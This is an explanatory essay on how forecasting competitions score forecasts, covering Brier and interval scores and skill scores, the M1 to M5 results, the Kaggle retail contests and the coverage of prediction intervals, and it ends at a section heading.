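# What forecasting competitions show about trusting machine predictions

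## How forecasts are scored and what a competition tests

A forecasting competition is an open contest in which many forecasters predict the same outcomes without having seen them, and the organisers score every entry by one published rule. The outcomes may be numbers, such as next month's sales of a product, or events, such as whether a government falls before June. The entrants may be people, statistical formulas, neural networks or, more recently, language models that process news articles and output a probability. People now use AI systems to predict demand, disease, prices and politics, and many of these systems give a confidence level with each prediction. About fifty years of contests provide a record of how accurate such predictions have been and whether such confidence was justified.

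Forecasting competitions grew out of a dispute over a 1979 study. Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared forecasting methods on 111 time series (measurements in date order, such as monthly sales) and told the Royal Statistical Society that sophisticated methods had done badly against simple ones. The statistician Hyndman recounts in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* that one discussant suspected the two lacked the skill to use the sophisticated methods properly. They responded with 1,001 series and let other people make the forecasts. Hyndman describes this "M-competition" as open to anyone, but Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021), in *The future of forecasting competitions*, count seven participants, all of whom the organiser knew and invited by telephone or post. The fifth M-competition, M5, drew 8,229 participants from 101 countries in 2020.

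### Why a developer's own test is weaker

Most claims about a new forecasting method come from the people who built it. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, point out that these people also choose the accuracy measure, the rival methods and the test data, and that any of these choices can favor the new method. Publication bias adds to the problem, since disappointing results tend to go unpublished. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, cite an experiment in which a careful choice of four test datasets could make 46% of the compared models look like the best one. A developer who tries a dozen datasets and reports only those where the method did well will produce the same kind of bias, even without meaning to mislead.

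In a competition, the organisers rather than the entrants choose the data and the scoring rule, and they announce the rule before the forecasts come in. If they do the job properly, they also publish the failures alongside the winners. Every entrant forecasts the same data, which matters because, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations. Someone forecasting rain in the Sahara, for example, can build a good record with little skill because it is almost always dry there.

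Organisers can fool themselves too, by explaining whatever ranking emerges as if they had expected it. Makridakis and colleagues therefore want organisers to write down their hypotheses beforehand, as those of M4 and M5 did, and to collect the entrants' code. The M4 organisers reproduced the vast majority of the methods, but for M5 the organisers obtained code only from the winners and a few others in the top 50.

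### Baselines and skill scores

An average error means little by itself. Missing by 5% is poor for next year's population and very good for next year's oil price. So forecasters compare each method with a baseline, a cheap and simple forecast that any method must beat to show skill. The usual ones are:

- the last value: tomorrow will be like today;
- the same season last year: this December's sales will equal last December's;
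- exponential smoothing: an average of past values in which older values count for steadily less;
- the base rate: if one in ten similar bills became law, give this one 10%;
- the market price: if a contract that pays a dollar when an event happens trades at 30 cents, read that as roughly 30%.

Forecasters can look good when they are compared with a weak baseline. On Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, organisers have often compared entrants with dummy forecasts. Makridakis and colleagues list a contest on bakery sales where the benchmark was a forecast of seven for everything. Petropoulos and colleagues ask for stronger benchmarks, with naive methods as a minimum and popular general-purpose methods, such as exponential smoothing, as well.

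The skill score turns the comparison into one number. Where a perfect forecast would have zero error, the formula is

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ baseline's error)

If the baseline misses by 20 units on average and the forecaster by 15, the skill score is 1 − 15/20 = 0.25, meaning the forecaster's average error is a quarter smaller than the baseline's. A score of zero means the forecaster did no better than the baseline. A forecaster who misses by 25 units on average scores −0.25, and the user would have done better with the baseline.

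Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects that a skill score of 1 is often unattainable because part of the uncertainty lies outside the forecaster's control. A score of 0.3 may therefore be close to the best possible in one field and poor in another. He also shows that small samples bias the score. If two forecasters' errors follow the same bell curve, they are equally good, so a skill score comparing their squared errors should average zero. Over N forecasts, it instead averages 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and about −0.02 for a hundred.

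Luck can also decide a ranking. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) check for this in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks. They compute skill against the same-season-last-year baseline, then redraw the set of tasks at random 1,000 times. If one model's lead over another vanishes in many of the redrawn sets, the lead reflects the choice of tasks more than a difference between the models.

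### Errors in numbers

Competitions that mix series of different sizes need an error measure without units. Percentage error divides the miss by the actual value, so a forecast of 110 for an outcome of 100 is 10% off. It is easy to understand, but it can become huge when the actual value is close to zero and is undefined at zero. Scaled error divides the miss by the average past miss of a naive baseline on the same series. If the baseline missed by 8 on average and the new forecast misses by 6, the scaled error is 0.75.

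The measure also determines which forecast is best. Petropoulos and colleagues note that the average of the possible outcomes minimises squared error, while the median (the middle value) minimises absolute error. A spare part that sells on one day in four has median daily sales of zero, so the best forecast under absolute error is zero every day, and a warehouse that followed it would stock none. Entrants have to know the measure in advance because they will reasonably tailor their forecasts to it.

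### Scoring probabilities

The most common rule for scoring forecasts of events is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.81 and one who gave it 60% scores 0.36. If it does happen, they score 0.01 and 0.16. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

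Squaring the difference encourages forecasters to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, saying 90% gives 0.25, and saying 100% gives 0.30. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does best by saying 70%. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". Many natural-looking rules lack it. If the organisers scored each forecaster by the probability they had put on the actual outcome, with higher scores being better, the same forecaster would do best by claiming 100%. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that a US influenza forecasting challenge used an improper rule until its 2018/2019 edition. The skill score also slightly distorts the incentive, even when the underlying score is proper, though Gneiting and Raftery report that for the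 Brier score the gain from dishonesty shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

Prizes can remove the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) describes how winner-take-all contests push entrants to take big risks instead of reporting what they believe. Under a proper rule, a contestant who thinks each of ten unrelated events has an 80% chance gets the best expected score by saying 80% each time. But saying 100% each time produces a perfect score about one time in nine, and if only first place wins a prize, that may be the better bet. So the winner of a small contest could have won by taking risks and getting lucky, without being the best forecaster.

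The Brier score combines two qualities that matter separately to anyone relying on a forecast. One is calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events given a 70% probability, for example, should happen about 70% of the time. The other is the ability to distinguish more likely events from less likely ones. Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A second forecaster says 80% on a third of the days and 5% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. That forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better (lower) score of 0.085.

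Suppose a third forecaster sorts the days exactly as the second did, but says 95% instead of 80% and 40% instead of 5%. The score worsens to 0.174. Anyone with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can correct this by mapping 95% back to 80% and 40% back to 5%. This correction, called recalibration, works as long as the forecaster keeps erring in the same way. It can't help the first forecaster, who didn't separate the days at all. The same limit applies to the confidence an AI system reports in its own answers. A system that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers to check.

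### Scoring ranges

Many forecasts come as a prediction interval, a range stated to contain the outcome with a given probability, often 95%. The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. Over many forecasts, 95% intervals should contain about 95% of outcomes.

Coverage alone is too easy to satisfy, because a forecaster can always widen the range. The interval score charges for width as well. For an interval with stated probability 1 − α, it is

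interval score = width + (2/α) × distance of any miss

and lower is better. For a 95% interval α is 0.05, so each unit of miss costs 40. Say the outcome is 115. The range 90 to 110 has a width of 20 and misses by 5, so it scores 20 + 40 × 5 = 220. The range 80 to 120 scores its width, 40. Had the outcome been 105, the narrow range would have won by 20 to 40.

The factor of 40 determines how wide a range a forecaster should give. Raising the top of the range by one unit always adds 1 to the score, but saves 40 if the outcome lies beyond it. Raising the top therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of an outcome above it exceeds 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same calculation applies at the bottom, so the best range leaves out 2.5% at each end, as a well-calibrated 95% interval does.

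Gneiting and Raftery demonstrated how much coverage can hide. They simulated a process whose uncertainty changes from step to step and compared three ways of setting a 95% interval, with 100,000 forecasts for each. (They report the scores with a minus sign; here lower is better.)

| How the interval was set | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the true uncertainty at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
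| One fixed range from the long-run spread | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average for 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The methods do equally well on coverage, but the third shrinks its range to a single point when uncertainty is greatest, which is when a user most needs the range.

Statisticians disagree about interval scoring. Makridakis and colleagues report that Hyndman considered the M4 contest's version rather ad hoc, and that other researchers proposed scoring whole probability distributions instead of intervals. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) defends the interval score for ranges that leave out equal probability at each end, the usual kind in contests. A practical compromise is to ask for many intervals at once, as the COVID-19 Forecast Hub did when it collected epidemic forecasts from many teams in the United States. It asked for eleven intervals and a median,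 and Bracher and colleagues explain how to average them into a weighted interval score.

They also show that two proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasts differently. In one example, two forecasts of a count centre on 60 and 80, and the outcome is 190. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, and it ranks the first forecast higher because that forecast was more spread out and so gave 190 a higher probability. The weighted interval score ranks the second higher because its numbers were closer to 190, which is arguably more useful to someone planning hospital beds.

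### Withheld data, live tests and backtests

In most competitions, the organisers take existing series, hide the last stretch and give entrants the rest. They can then score forecasts quickly and with little effort. The main weakness is that the hidden stretch is usually a single window of time, which may not be typical. Makridakis and colleagues acknowledge this about M5, whose entrants forecast one period of 28 days. Organisers can instead reveal the data in stages and ask for new forecasts each time, but then more entrants drop out. They can avoid this by collecting entrants' code and running it on many periods. The hidden values also exist outside the competition, and dates could help entrants find them, so Makridakis and colleagues advise against giving dates with data like M4's.

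In a live test, forecasters commit themselves before the outcome exists, so they cannot have seen it. Live tests also require organisers to wait for results, collect data and keep entrants interested, and only three of the seventeen major contests that Makridakis and colleagues reviewed were live. A live test covers only the period that happens to follow, so if nothing unusual occurs, it doesn't show how forecasters cope with a shock. Newer platforms try to make live testing routine. *TS-Arena* (2025), for example, registers forecasts in advance and scores them once the data arrive.

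A forecasting test is live only if the forecasts are made before the outcomes are known, so using recent data is not enough. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) compared forecasts of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, scoring models on hours that came after the models' public release. The paper states that this was not a live evaluation, because the forecasts were produced after the outcomes were known.

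A backtest scores forecasts of outcomes that are already known and relies on the forecaster to use only earlier information. It can cover years of history in an afternoon. One problem is that developers can rerun it as often as they like. The other is leakage, meaning information about the outcome that reaches the forecaster. Outsiders can rarely rule out leakage in a model trained on vast collections of data because, according to *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), makers of pretrained forecasting models disclose their training data in summary at best.

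### How far a contest result carries

Even a clean test supports conclusions only about cases like the ones in it. M5 used sales from ten American stores of one retailer, and Makridakis and colleagues doubt that its findings would transfer to a grocer in China or a fashion shop. They ask organisers to include varied data, several test periods, and conditions under which past patterns fail, such as recessions and pandemics, because stable conditions offer little challenge. They also suggest entering past winners as baselines, so that each contest measures progress since the last. In *The M4 Forecasting Competition*, practitioners at Google welcomed the open sharing of data and solutions but saw differences between the contest and the forecasting problems they meet at work.

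None of the seventeen contests in the review asked entrants for a decision, such as how much stock to order, or scored forecasts by the money they would have saved or the shortages they would have prevented.

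## Contests on withheld data: when complex methods beat simple ones

Contests on withheld data provide the longest record of how forecasting methods compare. From 1979 until 2018, simple methods in these contests roughly matched or beat complex ones. Complex methods then won the M4 and M5 contests, but more than 90% of M5 teams did worse than exponential smoothing.

### The 1979 study and M1

In the 1970s the Box-Jenkins method was the most popular statistical approach to forecasting. An analyst studies how strongly each value in a series correlates with earlier values, picks a formula from a family called ARIMA, fits it, checks what it leaves unexplained and revises it. An ARIMA formula predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors. The analyst often first replaces the values with their changes from one period to the next.

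Exponential smoothing takes far less work. It keeps a running level and updates it with one line:

new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old level

If α is 0.3, the old level is 100 and the latest value is 120, the new level is 106. In the simplest version, 106 is then the forecast for every future period.

Smoothing won on Makridakis and Hibon's 111 series. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) puts smoothing's advantage over Box-Jenkins at 2.61%. Even the seasonally adjusted naive forecast, which removes the seasonal pattern, repeats the last value and restores the pattern, was 1.4% more accurate than Box-Jenkins.

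The statisticians who objected reasoned from the theory that every series obeys some model. Maurice Priestley held that a method's performance depends on that model and on the analyst's ability to identify it. If the theory is right, an analyst who finds the model can't lose to a crude average except by luck, so a poor result for Box-Jenkins must mean that someone applied it badly. Chris Chatfield drew that conclusion about Makridakis and Hibon. In 1974, when Paul Newbold and Clive Granger reported from 106 series that averaging several forecasts improved accuracy, Priestley had similarly replied that averaging could help only if the Box-Jenkins model was inadequate. Hyndman finds the idea of a single true model absurd, because real data come from processes much more complicated than any model a forecaster might write down.

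Experts in each method produced the forecasts for the first M-competition (M1), which Makridakis and his co-organisers published in 1982. The 1,001 series came from demography, industry and economics, and the shortest had nine observations. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, recall that a simple exponential smoothing method was the most accurate, contrary to expectations. Averages of several methods did better than the methods they averaged. The ranking changed with the error measure and with how far ahead the forecasts reached, so no method was best for all purposes.

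*Why didn't Box-Jenkins win (again)* raised a better objection to M1 than the charge of incompetence. It examined 111 of the M1 series and found that many were very short, had obvious breaks or carried little information about their own future. If such series are typical, the paper concluded, extrapolating a series from its own past will often fail. This weakens M1 as evidence for simple methods, since a complex method can learn almost nothing from nine observations. According to the University of Nicosia's *M1 competition*, Newbold objected to using any single contest to settle such a complex issue.

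Makridakis ran the next contest, M2, live between 1987 and 1989, with 29 series and five forecasters who could use inside company information. Their judgment did not improve on the statistical forecasts. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) note that simple models beat ARIMA in the 1979 study, M1 and M2.

### M3 and early neural networks

M3, published in 2000, compared 24 methods on 3,003 series. The International Institute of Forecasters lists nearly half of the series as monthly and most of the rest as quarterly or yearly. A new method, Theta, was the most accurate on average. Its inventors described it in a complicated way, but Hyndman and a colleague later showed that it amounts to averaging two forecasts, one from a straight line through the data and one from exponential smoothing with a constant drift added.

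Makridakis and Petropoulos report that Theta beat Box-Jenkins by 1 percentage point of error, simple exponential smoothing by 1.31 points and the seasonally adjusted naive forecast by 2.46 points. Theta's average error was about 13%, compared with about 14% for an automatic Box-Jenkins procedure, so Theta's error was roughly 7% smaller in relative terms.

The organisers said that M3 confirmed their earlier findings. Hyndman is less sure, because neither of the two best methods was obviously simple at the time. One of them was ForecastPro, a commercial program that used a statistical criterion to choose between exponential smoothing and ARIMA for each series. The methods counted as "simple" thus included an automated procedure that few of its users could have written themselves.

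Only one M3 entrant used a neural network, and it did relatively poorly. In 2006 Sven Crone organised a follow-up, NN3, to attract more neural networks. Entrants submitted over 60 algorithms for 111 of the monthly M3 series, and none beat the original M3 contestants. Hyndman blames the shortness of the series. A neural network has many parameters to set, and even the longest series had only 126 observations.

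### M4: a hybrid wins

M4, held in 2018, was large enough to test that explanation, with 100,000 series recorded at intervals from hourly to yearly. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, note that the organisers expected complex machine-learning methods to be no more accurate than simple ones. Of the 248 people and teams who took part, 50 submitted forecasts for every series, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far-reaching contributions to the theory and practice*.

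The main baseline in the M4 competition was the average of three kinds of exponential smoothing: one without a trend, one with a trend, and one whose trend gradually flattens out. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) report in *The M4 Competition* that all six entrants using machine learning alone were less accurate than this baseline, and only one of them beat the seasonally adjusted naive forecast. Twelve of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations of mostly statistical methods. But contrary to the organisers' expectation, the top two entries both combined machine learning with statistical methods. Makridakis and Petropoulos put the winner's margin over the baseline at 9.4%.

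Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won the M4 competition. In *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, Smyl (2020) explains why a neural network struggles with data like M4's. The series came without dates, so a network could not learn that December is busy. They also differed enormously in size. The usual remedy is to rescale every series to the range from 0 to 1, but then a series that grew from 100 to 110 looks much like one that grew from 100 to 200.

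Smyl left the level and the seasonal pattern to exponential smoothing and had the network forecast only what remained. For a monthly series the calculation runs like this:

level = α × (latest value ÷ its seasonal factor) + (1 − α) × old level

forecast = level × network's multiplier × seasonal factor of the month ahead

Suppose a shop sells 240 units in December, when sales usually run 20% above average. Dividing by 1.2 to remove the seasonal effect gives 200. With an old level of 190 and α at 0.3, the new level is 193. The network receives recent months' seasonally adjusted sales as ratios to that level, and might predict underlying sales next month of 1.03 times the level. If January sales usually run 20% below average, the forecast is 193 × 1.03 × 0.8, or about 159.

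Each series had its own smoothing parameter α and seasonal factors, but large groups of series shared one network. The network could therefore learn typical trends from thousands of series, a practice known as cross-learning. One training procedure adjusted the network and the series-specific values together to reduce the forecast error. Smyl then averaged the forecasts from several training runs.

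The runner-up used machine learning to decide how much weight to give each of several standard methods. In *FFORMA*, Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020) first computed features of many series, which are numbers that summarise how a series behaves. They trained a program to turn those features into weights for the methods, aiming to minimise the error of the weighted average. For a new series, they computed the same features and used the program to set the weights. In M4 they combined seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method.

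Their weighting program used gradient-boosted trees, which dominated later contests. A decision tree splits cases into groups by yes-or-no questions and predicts an average for each group. If a bakery sells 70 loaves a day at weekends and 42 on weekdays, a tree that splits only on weekends predicts those two numbers. On weekends with a promotion the bakery sells 90, so the tree's prediction is 20 too low. A second tree, trained on the first one's errors, splits on promotions and adds part of the missing 20. A third is trained on the remaining errors, and the program may build hundreds. Because every prediction comes from averages of past cases, boosted trees can't extend a rising trend beyond the range of their data unless someone corrects for it.

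Sixteen M4 methods beat the baseline, by an average of 4.49%. In their M5 paper, Makridakis and colleagues describe the top two entries as about as accurate as the median of four ordinary statistical methods, which anyone could run on a laptop. One participant told the organisers that running five home computers almost constantly for four and a half months had led to a huge electricity bill. Michael Gilliland, a forecasting specialist whom Bojer and Meldgaard cite, judged the gains from machine learning in M4 too small to justify its cost in practice.

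M4 entrants also lacked most of what a business forecaster would know. They had the past values, the interval between them and a broad label such as "finance", but no prices, promotions or holidays. The organisers excluded series with sporadic sales, and most of the series were unrelated to one another, which limited how much entrants could gain from cross-learning.

### Six business contests on Kaggle

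Meanwhile, companies had been running contests on Kaggle with the information that M4 lacked. Forecasting researchers largely ignored these contests until Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed six of them, held between 2014 and 2018. They compared the first- and 50th-place entries with the better of two naive forecasts, one that repeated the most recent value and one that repeated the most recent value from the same season.

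| Contest | Series | Winner's main methods | Error removed, 1st place | Error removed, 50th place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart store sales, 2014 | 3,331 | Statistical | 27% | 11% |
| Walmart in stormy weather, 2015 | 255 | Statistical | 30% | 25% |
| Rossmann store sales, 2015 | 1,115 | Boosted trees | 74% | 71% |
| Wikipedia page views, 2017 | about 145,000 | Neural networks | 27% | 18% |
| Corporación Favorita groceries, 2018 | about 210,000 | Boosted trees and neural networks | 60% | 59% |
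| Recruit restaurant visits, 2018 | 821 | Boosted trees and neural networks | 27% | 25% |

These gains look much larger than M4's, mostly because the baseline is weaker. Bojer and Meldgaard left out exponential smoothing because the data had gaps, which have to be filled before smoothing can be used. In the contest for Rossmann, a German drugstore chain, the winner's error was 74% lower than the naive forecast's but only 31% lower than that of a simple forecast, the median of past sales for the same store, weekday, year and promotion status. The median alone therefore achieved much of the 74% reduction.

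Simple entries also came close to the winners in several contests. In the 2014 Walmart contest, the third-placed entrant lined up the holidays from year to year, averaged the two closest weeks of the previous year and adjusted for growth and warm days. The result was 4% worse than the winner's. In the restaurant contest, a Kalman filter, a statistical technique that updates an estimate as each observation arrives, came 33rd but was 2.4% behind first place.

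The two earliest contests went to statistical methods and the last four to machine learning. Better software explains some of that change. XGBoost, the first successful program for boosted trees, did not exist when the 2014 contest began, and Bojer and Meldgaard say it is impossible to know who would win the two Walmart contests today. They also point to differences in the data, which in the later contests had many zeros or sudden jumps and came with useful outside information, such as promotions, holidays or restaurant reservations.

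The evidence has gaps, because Kaggle did not require entrants to publish their methods and many in the top 25 never did. Kaggle also kept the test data secret after the contests closed, so nobody could check whether the winner's lead was statistically significant or would have held under another error measure.

Bojer and Meldgaard used the six contests to predict what would happen in M5 before its results were known. They expected boosted trees and neural networks to beat the standard baselines, entrants to train on many series at once, and averages of several models to take the top places. They were right about all three. They also expected the best entries to combine trees with neural networks, but the winner used only trees.

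### M5: large gains for a few teams

Entrants in M5 forecast daily sales over 28 days for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores, or 30,490 combinations of product and store. The organisers also scored the forecasts' totals by department, category, store and state, which brought the number of series to 42,840. Entrants had more than five years of sales history, along with prices, holidays, sporting events and the days on which each state's stores accepted food-assistance benefits. The point-forecast half of the contest had 7,092 participants on 5,507 teams.

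Makridakis and colleagues scored forecasts with a scaled measure based on squared errors, so that entrants would not gain by forecasting zero for products that seldom sell. Series with higher dollar sales counted for more within each level of the hierarchy, and the twelve levels counted equally. The single series for total sales therefore carried as much weight in the final score as all 30,490 product-and-store series together.

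The best of the 24 baselines applied exponential smoothing to each product in each store and added up the results to get the totals. The winner's error was 22.4% smaller than this baseline's. Four other teams beat the baseline by more than 20%, and every team in the top 50 beat it by more than 14%.

Most teams had nothing like that success:

| Baseline | Teams that beat it with their chosen entry | Teams that would have beaten it with their best entry |
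|---|---|---|
| Last value | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Same season's last value | 35.8% | 48.8% |
| Exponential smoothing, added up | 7.5% | 12.2% |

The gap between the two columns comes from how teams chose their final forecast. Until the end of May 2020, a public leaderboard scored up to five submissions a day from each team on one 28-day period. The organisers then released the data for that period and asked for forecasts of the next 28 days, without feedback. Each team could enter only one set of forecasts for the final ranking, and 257 teams entered one that did worse than exponential smoothing even though they had earlier submitted something that would have beaten it. Some of those better submissions were probably lucky, since a team that tries many variants will usually find one that fits any given month. But a company choosing among forecasting models also has to pick one before it knows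 the outcome.

The winner, YeonJun Im, was an undergraduate in South Korea with little experience of forecasting sales. He used LightGBM, a fast program for boosted trees, and trained a separate model for each store, each category within a store and each department within a store, 110 in all. He built two versions of each, only one of which fed its own earlier predictions back in as if they were sales. Each product's forecast was the plain average of the predictions from the six models that applied to it.

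The runner-up, Matthias Anderer, also averaged boosted trees, then scaled their forecasts to agree with a neural network's forecasts of the larger totals. The third-placed team averaged 43 neural networks. Makridakis and colleagues call M5 the first M-competition in which all the top methods were pure machine learning and clearly better than every statistical baseline. They make the same claim about the whole top 50, but they obtained descriptions of only 17 of those methods, so the claim is better supported for the five prizewinners.

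The top 50 teams improved on exponential smoothing by an average of 40% for total sales, about 23% for departments and similar groupings, and 3% for individual products. Daily sales of a single product in one shop are mostly chance, but adding up thousands of products cancels much of the random variation, leaving weekly patterns and holiday effects that a good model can learn.

The scoring rule also affected the ranking. *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* (Kolassa, 2021) compared the entries with exponential smoothing series by series. The winner was more accurate than smoothing on only 58.5% of the series. Anderer was more accurate on only 6.7%, which Kolassa attributes to his submitting whole numbers, but came second because his forecasts of the larger totals were so accurate. Exponential smoothing beat all five prizewinners on 19.3% of the series. When the organisers ranked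 the top 50 by average position across all series, weighting each series equally, the winner fell to 13th and Anderer to 47th, behind the smoothing baseline. In M4, the five most accurate entries were also the top five by average position.

### Does complexity harm accuracy?

Five years before M5, the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong reviewed comparisons of simple and complex methods and argued that complexity harms accuracy. The M5 results contradict this as a general rule. Im's 220 models were not simple in any ordinary sense, and their error on data he had not seen was more than a fifth lower than that of the best baseline. The M5 organisers nevertheless listed this result under "simple ML methods", presumably because Im needed little statistical theory and relied on trial and error. The two sides can partly disagree because they use "simple" in different senses,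 since a method may be easy to run but impossible for its user to follow.

A weaker version of the claim, that complexity tends to harm accuracy in the hands of a typical user, fits the M5 results better. If it is true, a contest full of data scientists should produce a small group of excellent entries and many that lose to exponential smoothing, as M5 did. The results can't establish that complexity caused the losses, because Kaggle's privacy rules kept the organisers from learning which methods most of the losing teams had used.

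Kolassa provocatively suggests treating the 7.5% as a very rough prior probability that an attempt to beat exponential smoothing will succeed, meaning the chance one should assume before seeing any other evidence. He advises companies tempted to invest heavily in data scientists to compare the data scientists' work with simple methods that cost a fraction as much.

The 7.5% success rate probably understates a serious team's chance of beating the baseline. Most teams made a single submission, and Kolassa concedes that many may have lost interest after their first attempt. According to the organisers, 2,939 of the 5,507 teams submitted nothing after the leaderboard phase ended, when the most recent month of sales became available. Even if all 415 successful teams were among the 2,568 that did submit in the final phase, only 16% of that group would have beaten the baseline. Dropouts could therefore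 explain about half of the gap between 7.5% and a figure like 25%.

Kolassa also argues that the prior should not carry over to other retailers. Walmart follows an "everyday low price" strategy and relies little on promotions, so its sales are unusually smooth and easy to forecast with exponential smoothing. Most retailers run promotions constantly, in forms that can't be predicted from past sales alone. For example, a customer might get 20% off three units of one product for buying two of another. For these retailers, a model that takes promotions into account should beat smoothing more often and by more. The Rossmann contest, where promotions and holidays mattered a great deal, fits this expectation. Standard time-series methods did badly there, and the best entry that relied on them finished 26th even though it also used boosted trees.

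Kolassa adds that Kaggle's rankings, like winner-take-all prizes, encourage risky forecasts, so some leaders may have placed highly by luck. He does not think luck explains the success of boosted trees, because they have done well in contest after contest. That record is a better reason to trust the technique than one winner's 22.4% margin in a single month.

### When complexity paid

Complex methods did best when they had many related series to learn from. Essentially all of the top 50 teams in M5 trained models on many series at once, and those series were related because the products shared the same calendar, stores and customers. In the restaurant contest, with 821 series and 15 months of history, the types of neural network that had excelled on Wikipedia and grocery data finished about 2% behind the winner. Bojer and Meldgaard suggest that the dataset was too small, at less than a hundredth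 the size of the other two.

Outside information helped when it was the kind forecasters would know in advance. In M5, adding promotions and special events to an exponential smoothing baseline cut its error by 5.7% on average and by 25.5% for total sales. Adding outside information to an ARIMA baseline cut its error by 13%. Simple methods can also use some of this information, so part of machine learning's advantage over them comes from the inputs rather than the algorithm. Weather and economic indicators added little in the Kaggle contests, even though entrants in the stormy-weather contest had the actual weather rather than a forecast.

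The successful teams also tested their models on several past periods. Im used the last four 28-day periods and compared the models on both their average error and how much it varied between periods. The models that used their own earlier predictions as inputs were more accurate on average but less stable, so he averaged the two kinds. Averaging is the one practice that helped in all five M-competitions. Makridakis and colleagues calculated that a plain average of five top-50 entries, each the best at some level of the hierarchy, would have beaten Im by another 2%, though nobody could have known which five to choose before the results.

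The level of detail mattered just as much. Croston's method, from 1972, is a standard way to forecast sales of products that sell only occasionally. Im's error was 77.9% smaller than Croston's for Walmart's total sales, but only 4.5% smaller for a single product in a single store. A shop manager forecasting single products would see only the smaller improvement, though a software supplier could truthfully advertise the larger one.

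## Prediction intervals in the contests: promised and achieved coverage

A shop manager with a sales forecast of 200 units needs more spare stock if the forecast is usually off by 80 than if it is usually off by 10. A prediction interval should distinguish these cases, but it can do so only if its stated probability is right. Researchers have checked this on M-competition data by counting how many outcomes fell inside the intervals. In data from the early contests, 95% intervals from standard methods typically contained about 80% of outcomes. In M4, two teams' intervals came close to 95%.

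### M1: 95% intervals that held 78%

Forecasters usually build an interval from a method's errors on the past data used to fit it. They compute the standard deviation of those errors, a measure of their typical size, and assume that future errors will follow a bell curve with the same spread. A 95% interval then extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the forecast. With a forecast of 200 and a standard deviation of 10, it runs from about 180 to 220.

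*Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* (1987) tested prediction intervals on the 1,001 series of M1. The share of past values that fell outside the intervals was close to what theory predicts. The share of future values that fell outside was much higher for the great majority of series, horizons and methods.

In *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, Gardner (1988) cites a re-examination of 111 of the 1,001 series in which 95% intervals from Box-Jenkins-type models contained only about 80% of outcomes. He then forecast all 1,001 series with a version of exponential smoothing whose trend gradually flattens out. He measured past errors separately for forecasts one period ahead, two periods ahead and so on, and made the intervals wider where those errors were larger. When he assumed the errors followed a bell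 curve, the intervals still contained only 78.2% of outcomes.

Gardner's remedy was to replace the bell curve with Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite standard deviation. It guarantees that at most 1/k² of the probability lies k or more standard deviations from the mean. Setting 1/k² to 5% gives a k of about 4.47. The interval around the forecast of 200 would then run from about 155 to 245, more than twice as wide as before.

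| Share of outcomes inside 95% intervals | Bell curve | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,001 series, all horizons | 78.2% | 96.4% |
| One period ahead | 86.2% | 98.6% |
| Six periods ahead | 71.8% | 93.3% |
| Eighteen periods ahead | 74.4% | 95.5% |
| Yearly series (sample of 111) | 63.3% | 83.3% |
| Quarterly series (sample of 111) | 71.7% | 95.7% |
| Monthly series (sample of 111) | 80.3% | 95.9% |

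Coverage fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, but the low point at six periods partly reflects the mix of data. The yearly series had the worst coverage, and Gardner forecast them only up to six periods ahead, so average coverage recovered at longer horizons. Most yearly series were very short. For series with fewer than 20 past observations, the bell-curve intervals contained 57.3% of outcomes, and even the Chebyshev intervals contained only 82.7%.

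The wide intervals succeeded, but their results also show how badly the usual assumptions failed. If future errors had followed a bell curve with the same spread as past errors, fewer than one outcome in 100,000 would have landed more than 4.47 standard deviations from the forecast, but on M1 about one in 28 did. Gardner concedes that the same multiplier might not work as well on other data, since Chebyshev's guarantee doesn't hold if future errors are more spread out than past ones.

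Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, complains that realistic 95% intervals may become so embarrassingly wide that they are of little practical use. But Gardner's method needed a multiplier not far below 4.47 to cover 95% of outcomes. A narrower interval would have looked more useful but overstated what the forecaster knew. Clive Granger proposed stating 50% intervals instead, since they depend less on rare extreme errors. Chatfield dislikes this too, because half the outcomes would then fall outside the interval.

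### M3: better coverage for monthly data

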